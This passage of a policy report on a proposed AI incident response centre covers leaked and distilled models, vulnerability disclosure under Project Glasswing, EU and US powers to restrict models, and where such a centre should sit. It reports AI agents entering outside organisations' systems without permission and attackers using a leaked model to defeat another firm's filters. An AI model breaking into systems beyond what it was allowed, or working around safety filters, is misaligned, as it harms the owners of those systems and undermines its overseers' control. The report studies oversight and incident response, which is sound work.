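A technique that works on the first try and is already on social media would score high on the last two, even if it unlocks little. The scale would help a duty officer decide whom to wake, but the officer would also want to know how many people have already used the jailbreak, which the scale does not directly score. The centre should do its own scoring, because developers have a reason to score jailbreaks of their own models low, and in June Anthropic and the government disagreed sharply about the same jailbreak.

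### Why nobody can recall weights

In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but people were already passing the files to each other directly, and a website can't delete a copy on a disconnected hard drive. O'Brien, Ee and Williams accepted that their measures were "largely unenforceable" for open models.

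A thief who wants to use the model may be harder to deal with than someone who publishes the weights, because the thief has good reason to keep quiet. The developer might learn of the theft only from its network records, if at all.

A leak can also weaken models that have not leaked. In another of the IAPS cases, people use a leaked model to design attacks on a rival company's filters faster than the company can repair them. The company shuts its model down even for approved customers, because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. It then gets a copy of the leaked model and trains its filters against that copy. A centre could help by finding a clean copy and passing it to every developer at risk.

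**Tracing copies** mostly helps to find the source of a leak. A developer can put a different hidden mark in each partner's copy. When a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online in January 2024, the company said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a marked copy. Hosting sites can look for further copies by searching for files with the same hash, but this fails if someone changes the file even slightly, such as by compressing it. Analysts then have to compare how the models behave.

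**Hosting and computing companies** can refuse to store or run a stolen model. O'Brien and colleagues, in their 2024 proposal on dangerous capabilities, also suggest that computing companies disable AI systems that behave like computer worms and look for suspicious customers, much as banks look for money laundering. This could work against a criminal who has to rent expensive hardware to run a large model, but not against a government with its own data centre or for a small model that runs on a laptop. Computing companies also can't easily see what their customers run without inspecting private work. The centre should send all these companies the same warning at once, because a customer cut off by one can quickly move to another.

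**Preparing likely targets** is the most useful measure because it works even if nobody finds any of the stolen copies. If the model is good at hacking, network owners can install patches early and disconnect equipment that does not need to be online. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, there would be no account for a provider to close. Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover everyone who deploys a model, not only its developer.

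### Copying a model through its answers

A company can copy some of a model's abilities without having its weights, by sending the model a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and developers commonly use it on their own models to make cheaper versions.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two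 people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Both governments have a point, since the technique is standard and not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. It is hard to judge from outside how much the technique has helped the Chinese companies, because they also have capable researchers.

A response centre needs to find out whether the copy learned a dangerous ability from the original model. Filters reduce this risk because the copy can't learn directly from answers the original refused to give. But ordinary programming skill is also useful for hacking, and the copy may not have learned to refuse anything. The original developer can look for accounts that send unusually systematic questions and slow or close them, but a determined company can spread its questions over many accounts, and the developer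 doesn't control the weights of the resulting copy.

A centre should leave the commercial dispute over a copied model to governments and courts. It should act if tests show that the copy has dangerous capabilities and no working safeguards. It would then need help from the company that made the copy, which will be less willing to cooperate if the centre has been accusing it of theft.

### Warning defenders without teaching attackers

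If testers discover that a model can design a toxin that existing laboratory tests miss, poisoners would learn from a public warning that the idea works and which model to try. But if the testers say nothing, laboratories will have no reason to develop a better test.

In 2024, after interviewing 66 experts, O'Brien and colleagues proposed a clearinghouse that is meant to control the order in which people learn about a dangerous capability. Whoever discovers the capability tells both the developer and the clearinghouse, which the proposal calls the coordinator. The plan works only if attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. Once they know about it and can get such a model, secrecy mainly keeps information from defenders, and the centre should publish whatever helps them.

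For the toxin, a centre could work to a plan like this:

| Who is told | When | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Within the hour | All the evidence, so that it can restrict the model |
| A few vetted toxin specialists | The same day | The design, so that they can check it and start on a test |
| Other developers | Within days | How to check their own models and which requests to block |
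| Companies that make DNA to order | When specialists can describe suspicious orders | What to refuse, without the full reason |
| Hospitals and laboratories | When a test exists, or at once if anyone falls ill | Symptoms and how to test for the toxin |
| The public | When defences are ready, or the secret is out | What the danger was and what responders did |

Even a list of orders to refuse reveals some sensitive information, and any recipient might leak it. If each recipient has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak is about 40% with 50 recipients and about 10% with ten. The centre should therefore start with few recipients and have a public warning ready in case the information leaks.

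Many of the experts complained that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague, which could lead nervous companies to report everything and others to report nothing. A centre could reduce this problem by publishing examples, though examples involving biology would need careful wording.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

One hypothetical case in the 2024 proposal closely resembles the events of 2026. In it, a developer discovers during training that its model has become far better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, who brings in CISA, and they use the model to help defenders.

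Anthropic was in a similar position with Claude Mythos Preview. It withheld the model from the public and on 7 April 2026 launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access so they could repair important software. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in May, Anthropic said that no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

The launch made the ability public, so the plan relied entirely on limiting access. That gained about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger filters, and expected other companies to build similar models soon. Keeping the ability secret would probably not have worked for much longer, since 50 organisations were using the model.

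A coordinator might have suggested organisations that Anthropic had missed in April, but it would have been more useful in June, when Anthropic complained that the government's order gave no details of the jailbreak and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Under the 2024 proposal, Amazon's researchers would have sent the same report to Anthropic and the government, so the two could at least have based their arguments on the same document.

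In Glasswing's first month, partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed it.

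Anthropic publishes a running count for open-source software. Openwall (2026), which runs a security mailing list, preserved the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
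| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

### The dispute over the results

Critics focused mainly on the patches. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it about the rest. The harshest assessment was *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published in November by the security firm VulnCheck. The firm counted only 217 fixes, 15 of them since September, compared with 1,654 duplicate reports, and found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic.

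The count of 217 is too low. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that it covers only the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the count of 629 includes every patch Anthropic knows of, even if the maintainer never replied. Neither figure includes what partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. By the larger count, fixing did not stall in the autumn either. Garrity (2026) gave Anthropic's September figure as 421 in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, so maintainers patched about 200 more flaws in two months.

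The two exploited flaws don't settle much. They could mean that the flaws were never very dangerous, or that defenders got to them first.

VulnCheck's claims about the quality of the reports are better supported. Anthropic says 94.2% of findings proved valid, but outside firms had checked only about a sixth of them, and duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't plan to fix count as valid. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that the maintainer of curl, a widely used download tool, had checked 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities.

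Anthropic did not respond to Poireault's request for comment, but it had given three reasons for the low number of patches in May. Most reports were still within the usual 90-day deadline, some patches went uncounted, and maintainers were already overloaded, with some asking Anthropic to slow down. The deadline for those reports has since passed. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those reports would still have had no known patch in November. Some of the 967 were probably duplicates or mistakes, because Anthropic had sent most of the early reports unchecked, at maintainers' request.

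Anthropic's ledger partly addresses Schneier's complaint about trust. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding before releasing the details, so outsiders can later check the details against it. A centre could use the same method to prove when it learned of a danger without describing it. But a hash doesn't show that a finding is correct, as the ledger's withdrawn entries illustrate.

Fixing vulnerable software instead of the model worked best where the people who received the warning owned the software and had staff to fix it. Customers using one of Anthropic's public models on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Volunteers who maintain open-source software lacked the time and money to do the same. Anthropic has given $4 million to open-source security organisations and, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*,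 is offering $35 million in credits for its models. Credits may help maintainers write patches, but somebody still has to check each patch before millions of people install it.

A centre that passes on warnings should therefore ask how many the recipients can handle, send the worst first and offer people to help with repairs. Anthropic's new policy moves in this direction. The company will agree on a pace with maintainers before sending large numbers of reports, and will include a draft patch where it has one. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that from January 2027 the company will also publish serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90. In May, Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably leaves out flaws that nobody had patched yet, so 30 days may be less generous than it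 seems.

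## Legal powers to compel information and restrict a model

A developer can refuse almost anything a response centre asks for, such as logs or a delay before a restart. Local law determines whether anyone can overrule the developer. It may allow officials to demand documents, enter a company or test its model, issue a restriction order (a binding order to limit, suspend or withdraw a model), or punish the company. Responders need documents and tests within hours, and perhaps a restriction order the same day. A fine comes too late to help with the incident, though it may make other developers more careful.

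| Where | Demand documents | Enter or test | Order a restriction | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | Testing, including source code | Yes, never used | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US federal government | In investigations under general law | With a warrant or consent | Export controls; no general power | Under general law |
| California, New York, Illinois | Incident reports; subpoenas under general law | None known | None in their AI safety laws | $1 million to $3 million |
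| United Kingdom | None specific to frontier AI | By agreement | Emergency regulations, as a last resort | Under general law |
| China | For public services | For public services | For public services | Yes |

### The European Union's procedure

The AI Act has the only complete set of powers written for general-purpose models. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the powers to enforce them a year later. Models already on sale when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The procedure takes up four articles:

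1. Under Article 91, the European Commission can request the records that the Act requires developers to keep, and anything else it needs to judge compliance. It has to give its reasons and a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect or misleading answers.
2. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can test the model if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It first consults a board of national representatives. It can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The article does not mention entering the company's premises.
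3. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in testing, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers its own remedy, the Commission can make that binding instead.
4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules, withholds information, refuses access or ignores a requested measure. The developer can respond to preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

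The articles call these demands "requests", but a developer that refuses one risks a fine. The procedure suits a dispute lasting months. None of the articles sets an emergency timetable, and it is unclear how quickly the Commission could order a withdrawal. Article 93 mentions prior testing only for measures to reduce a risk, so the Commission could arguably order a model's withdrawal without testing it first. A developer would probably challenge that in court.

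### The AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns the summer's break-ins. In October 2026 the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI about the break-in at Hugging Face, and to Anthropic about a model that had got into three outside organisations. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

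Fischer and Presta call this an investigation, but the Commission had not formally opened one by early December. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying it had "only sent requests for information" and reported that it was assessing the replies. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc wrote that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisations based in the EU.

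Five months after the agents entered Hugging Face, the Commission was therefore still using Article 91. That pace is normal for a regulator but far too slow to help during a break-in.

The Commission also has a legal problem, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the break-ins. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission probably has a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI was already selling it in Europe, than over the unreleased research model, which did most of the damage.

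OpenAI's other disclosures to the Commission have been uneven. It filed an incident report about agents that allegedly took over a German website in May, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). It filed no official report on the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, as a spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI may have concluded that the RubyGems incident was not serious enough to report.

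### What American officials can do now

California, New York and Illinois enforce their AI safety laws with fines, and none of these laws creates an emergency power to restrict a model. A state can still sue, and a judge can order a company to stop doing something. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents. But this lawsuit came four months after the Hugging Face break-in.

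Federal agencies can sometimes apply their general powers to AI. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents when it investigates unfair or deceptive business practices. In the autumn it raised the possibility of legal action against AI companies over product safety, as Eastland reported. The FBI can search a developer's offices if a judge finds probable cause that they contain evidence of a crime, but a break-in that an AI agent carries out unprompted may not be a crime.

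The emergency statutes are poorly suited to AI incidents. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers' and collect information from industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports on the training of very large models, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Act exists to get companies to produce things, so using it to stop a model would stretch its purpose. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers threats from abroad. It might help against a foreign company running stolen weights, but it would do little about a test that an American developer had lost control of.

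The federal government has nevertheless forced a released model offline once, when its order of 12 June led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, identifies the order as an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Department, which tells a company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. Mills cites no document, but such a letter would explain why the order covered only foreign nationals, because export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

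The government can issue an export letter quickly because it doesn't have to hold a hearing, and the law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions. But Anthropic had to cut off every user to comply. The government also had no comparable way to restrict only Americans' access to the model, even if Americans had been misusing it.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

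The government can also refuse to buy from a company. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

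But in August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. Both rulings can stand for now because the two courts applied different laws, and this leaves developers unsure how far the government may go.

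Even if the designation is lawful, it is the wrong tool for an emergency. It restricts what the military and its suppliers can use, but it doesn't pause an agent, produce logs or stop other customers from using the model.

The appeals court's reasoning could also make responders' work harder. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This concern is understandable from a military customer, which does not want a supplier to change a system during an operation. But responders rely on the same ability when they ask a developer to disable a feature or withdraw a model. A developer that gave it up to win defence contracts would be much less able to help in an emergency.

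The California ruling also matters for restriction orders. A developer already in a dispute with the government will say that any order against it is punishment, and it may be right. The official who signs an order should therefore have no role in buying from the company, and should record the evidence before signing to guard against accusations of inventing it afterwards.

### Britain and China

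Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement. In a severe emergency, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to make temporary regulations if existing law is inadequate. The regulations lapse within 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them. Ministers could probably use the Act if an AI agent were shutting down hospitals, but not for a break-in at a single company.

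China's rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies to cooperate with inspections and explain their training data and algorithms. Authorities can suspend a service if the company refuses to correct a problem or the case is serious. The rules exclude models not offered to the public in China, so they have much the same gap for internal tests as the EU's rules.

### The proposals of November and December 2026

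On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations, none of which is law, that would let California order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Developers would have to prepare procedures for shutting down their models and have those procedures verified, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Lost Coast Outpost reports that the shutdown power would apply when companies refuse to contain their systems, and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on it with the legislature.

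*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal oversight, focuses on the power to enter developers' premises and test their models. It would place federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to their facilities and models. Within six months, government agencies would set hazard levels, as they do for dangerous pathogens. The framework does not propose a power to order shutdowns, so an examiner who found a dangerous model might have to rely on another agency to stop it.

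The SAFE AI Act would give the government both examiners to test AI models and the power to shut models down. Its three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A fuller draft followed in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. For more than a year, the secretary might therefore have to make shutdown decisions without the examiners the bill is meant to provide.

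Hashim and colleagues compare this bill with two others, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. In September, by contrast, a Senate draft combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

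The triggers for these powers are still vague. A bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems it deems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. A broad reading of that phrase could cover a capable model that has caused no harm. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* similarly criticises the California and SAFE proposals for leaving officials to decide under pressure what counts as an emergency.

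### Designing a restriction order

A usable order needs more detail than any of these proposals has so far made public. The following rules are one possible design:

| Part of the order | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An AI system has entered an outsider's systems without permission or is likely to, or it gives users a dangerous ability; and the developer cannot show that it has contained the danger |
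| Standard of proof | Reasonable grounds for an order of up to 72 hours; more likely than not for up to 30 days |
| Signature | The head of the regulator or a named deputy, with written reasons |
| Scope | The fewest versions, features and customers that will stop the harm |
| Expiry | Automatic after 72 hours or 30 days; only a court can extend it further |
| Appeal | A judge hears the developer within 72 hours, and the developer obeys in the meantime |
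| Third parties | Essential services get advance notice where possible, and exemptions where safe |

The low standard of proof at the start is the most controversial part. Aviation regulators had to decide whether to act on weak evidence when a Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, the second to do so in five months. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU the day after that. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said it had no basis for grounding it and waited until 13 March, when new evidence suggested that the two crashes were linked. In hindsight the quicker regulators were right. If they had been wrong, some flights would have been cancelled unnecessarily, whereas a third crash could have killed hundreds of people. A short order on weak evidence makes sense when waiting could do much more harm than the order.

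The developer should receive the evidence along with the order, unless disclosing it would help an attacker, in which case a judge with security clearance should see it instead. The order should also require resellers and cloud providers to pass the notice on to their customers, because a hospital may use a model through another company's product without knowing which model it is. An order cannot recall published weights, but it could stop a hosting company from running them.

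### An order based on uncertain evidence

Suppose three water companies report break-ins within two days. The commands used in each break-in came from a coding agent that a developer runs for 20,000 business customers. The customers whose accounts sent the commands deny involvement. Analysts think there is a 40% chance that the model acted on its own, a 35% chance that someone stole the accounts, and a 25% chance of another explanation, such as falsified logs. The developer blocks the three accounts but refuses to do more.

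Under California's proposal, the developer could argue that it had not refused to act. The trigger in the table avoids that argument, because the developer cannot show that the other accounts are safe. The regulator does not have to decide who is to blame before signing.

The regulator could order the developer to stop the agent from contacting computers outside each customer's own network. Suppose this would cost customers $2 million a day, or $6 million over 72 hours. Suppose also that another break-in would do $50 million of damage, and that there is a 50% chance of one during those 72 hours if either main explanation is correct. Given a 75% chance that one of them is correct, the expected damage is 75% × 50% × $50 million, or about $19 million, so the order is worthwhile if it would prevent most of that damage. Withdrawing the agent completely would cost $40 million a day, or $120 million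 over the same period. This is far more than the expected damage, so the current evidence does not justify it.

By the third day, investigators have found stolen passwords for all three accounts, and the analysts have lowered their probability that the model acted on its own to 10%. The developer can deal with stolen passwords by making every customer sign in again. The regulator can no longer say that the wider restriction is probably necessary, so that restriction expires.

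The restriction was reasonable, even though the explanation analysts first thought most likely was wrong. The customers still lost $6 million. Officials have little reason to keep orders narrow if the government never compensates anyone, but they may hesitate too long if it always does. A fair compromise would be to compensate customers when a court finds that the regulator lacked reasonable grounds.

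### Whether the centre should hold these powers

The simplest arrangement would be for the response centre to hold these powers itself. It will often know about an incident before anyone else, and a developer is more likely to agree to a pause if the person asking can order one. Giving the powers to a separate regulator also wastes time, since the regulator has to call in its own staff and read evidence that the centre has already seen.

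The case for keeping the centre purely voluntary is that developers will tell it things they would not tell a regulator. A developer that expects an order or a fine will consult its lawyers before it calls, which uses up time in the first hours, when time matters most. The White House task force seems to have recognised this when it advised agencies to ease liability. The FRONTIER Act could make this problem worse. Bureau of AI reports that the revised bill would add "civil penalties for near misses". If the bill fines companies for having near misses rather than for hiding them, companies will have a strong reason not to look for them.

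Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to Lost Coast Outpost. A voluntary centre, which would depend on the labs' goodwill, would face the same pressure whenever it considered warning the public against a developer's wishes. Some developers also want compulsory rules. OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory rules that include incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A company that reports voluntarily takes a risk that its silent competitors avoid, so it may well prefer a rule that binds them all.

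Aviation has tried to get the benefits of both by dividing the work. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes names from the reports before sharing them, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation that a pilot reports within ten days. The scheme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has received more than two million reports. NASA does not protect reports of crimes or accidents and passes them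 to the authorities.

This is good evidence that people report more freely to a body that cannot punish them, though the waiver probably accounts for some of the reports. The evidence may also apply less well to AI. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are so few frontier developers that a description of an incident may identify the company.

A body can have the power to compel evidence without the power to punish. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, can enter sites, inspect wreckage and issue subpoenas, but it cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. The law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Congress separated the NTSB from the Transportation Department in the mid-1970s so that it could criticise the department's agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration.

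The drawback is that the FAA can ignore what others find. It can also fail to act on its own data. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near that airport more than 15,000 times in just over three years. The FAA had the data and the power to change the helicopter routes. Giving one agency both information and authority therefore doesn't guarantee that it will use them.

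The divided model is the best of the three for AI. The response centre would take reports and help contain incidents, and a separate regulator would sign restriction orders and impose fines. Investigators with the power to demand evidence would examine the most serious cases afterwards. The regulator would need its own right to obtain logs, so that it would not have to take them from the centre's confidential files.

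The centre would still have to tell the regulator when a developer refuses to contain an immediate danger to other people. It should publish that rule in advance and pass on only the facts needed for an order, such as the model, the systems at risk and what the developer has refused to do. Developers would trust the centre somewhat less because they would know that calling it could lead to an order. But a developer could avoid an order by containing the danger, and the centre would have no say in any later fine.

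The July case shows how much would still depend on the regulator's judgement. Suppose OpenAI had told a centre about the break-in on its own server on 5 July, and the centre had failed to persuade it not to restart the tests two days later. The regulator would have had to decide whether the agents were likely to enter an outsider's systems. They had already reached the internet in May, so a 72-hour order would have been defensible. But the agents entered Hugging Face four days after the restart, so the pause would only have delayed that break-in unless someone had used the time to test whether the new containment worked.

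## Host institution, funding and capture

A centre's host and funders could influence whom it warns, even if it has no power to punish anyone. A body is captured when it serves those who fund, host or supply it instead of its mandate. Outsiders find capture hard to spot because there is usually also a defensible reason to delay a warning or rate an incident as minor.

### Five possible hosts

The table assumes a centre in the United States.

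| Host | Who appoints its head | Who can end it | Whose secrets it can hold | Who would distrust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University institute under government contract | The university | The sponsoring agency, by not renewing | Companies' and, with clearances, the government's | Privacy researchers; foreign developers |
| Security agency | The president, with Senate approval | Congress; the president can shrink it | Companies' and the government's | Foreign developers; people wary of surveillance |
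| AI safety institute | The commerce secretary | The secretary, unless a law protects it | Developers' test results; few classified files without a secure facility | Developers, if it reports to politicians; the public, if it also promotes the industry |
| Industry consortium | Member companies | Members, by leaving | Members' only | Victims, the public and smaller rivals |
| Independent statutory body | The president, with Senate approval | Congress | Whatever its law allows | Developers, if regulators can obtain its files |

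A centre hosted by a university, as CERT/CC is, has the widest access to other people's confidential information, but the university's other work for the government can damage trust, as it did in the Tor case. Cuts to the host's other funding can also hurt the centre. MITRE, the non-profit contractor that runs the CVE catalogue of software flaws, depends on similar contracts. In 2025 it planned to lay off more than 400 people after the government cancelled over $28 million of its contracts, as Quinn reported for the news site DIGIT.

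A security agency already has a night desk and foreign contacts, but an AI desk at CISA would compete with the agency's other work. When CISA ended six free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators, Geller (2026) attributed the decision to concerns about workload. CISA's leadership is also exposed to political pressure. In a letter published in May, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer complained that the agency still had no confirmed director (Senate Democrats, 2026). An acting head is easy to replace and may hesitate to publish a warning that the White House dislikes.

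The US AI safety institute has a good technical reputation. The Federation of American Scientists said its rigorous tests had earned the confidence of companies and officials, but called its funding precarious. The commerce secretary could also probably close the institute without asking Congress, since the secretary can re-establish it under a new name without doing so.

The best argument for an industry consortium comes from nuclear power. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. It inspects its members' plants and keeps the results confidential. The utilities had reason to take it seriously because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. AI developers may come to share that concern, but the nuclear institute also had the backing of a regulator that could close a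 plant.

A statutory body is the hardest option to abolish, but it also takes the longest to create. Congress could tailor secrecy rules to the body's needs, but members would first have to agree on those rules.

### How capture happens

Money is the most obvious route to capture. Tod Beardsley, a CVE programme board member who used to work at CISA, describes a mild case in an article for the security company runZero. CISA has three of the board's 24 seats and can't appoint anyone to the others, but it pays for everything, so Beardsley thinks it already has outsized influence without anyone there having to make threats.

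Developers could also capture the centre through its staff. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, later joined Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, the institute's head of AI safety, had earlier led a research team at OpenAI. Neither move implies wrongdoing, and a centre needs people with this experience. But an analyst who hopes to work for a developer soon has a reason not to annoy it. The centre could bar analysts from joining a developer for six months after handling one of its cases, and pay them in the meantime. If five analysts with assumed salaries of $200,000 left for developers each year, this would cost $500,000 a year. The centre could afford that, but some good candidates would still refuse the job.

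Developers can also put pressure on a centre without funding it, because they control access to their models. METR's investigation at OpenAI, for example, relied on free use of the company's models. A centre could pay the normal price for released models, but nobody sells access to unreleased ones. A developer that felt badly treated could take longer to answer the centre's next request.

Officials might press a centre to play down an incident at a company they favour, or to publicise one at a company they are in dispute with. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes the second possibility plausible. Hosting the centre outside government offers some protection against this pressure, but less if a single agency provides all its funding.

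### The CVE contract

On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE programme would expire the next day, and that the government seemed to have no plan to renew it. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months* gives the contract's value as $57.8 million. If the contract had lapsed, MITRE would have stopped adding new flaws to the catalogue and the website would eventually have gone offline, though old records would have stayed available elsewhere.

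That evening, CISA used an option to extend the contract until 16 March 2026. The CVE Board (2025) heard at its meeting the following afternoon that service would not be interrupted.

MITRE thanked the government for finding "incremental funding". Hartman, writing for CISA in *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, insisted that there had been "no funding issue", only a problem of contract administration. He may be right about that week. But Pete Allor, a board member, later said that the programme used to compete for leftover money in CISA's budget, which suggests that its funding was not secure either. The difference hardly mattered to anyone who relied on the catalogue, because either problem can stop a service.

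The service survived, but the scare gave people a reason to build alternatives. Board members announced a CVE Foundation, a non-profit meant to free the programme from control by a single government. Luxembourg's computer incident response centre launched a decentralised numbering system, according to The Stack's *CVE Board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, developed its own identifiers, and VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the CVE programme faltered.

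Backup catalogues are useful, but a catalogue works because everyone uses the same number for the same flaw. Similarly, if an AI response centre nearly closed and three others opened, victims would again not know whom to call.

In January 2026 the CVE Board learned that there was no "funding cliff in March" (CVE Board, 2026). According to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026), CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, and the money had apparently moved to a protected line in CISA's budget. Allor, a co-founder of the CVE Foundation, suggested there was now less need for a rival. Some Europeans remained uneasy, and discussions had reportedly begun about citing ENISA's identifiers in EU law instead of CVE numbers.

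The new arrangement is more stable but secret. MITRE refused a board member's repeated requests to see the contract, and a source close to the programme described it to CSO Online as "a mystery contract with a mystery number". Outsiders can't tell whether funding will keep up with the workload. O'Flaherty (2026) reports in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* that researchers using AI are finding flaws faster, and that the programme had published more than 67,000 flaws by mid-September.

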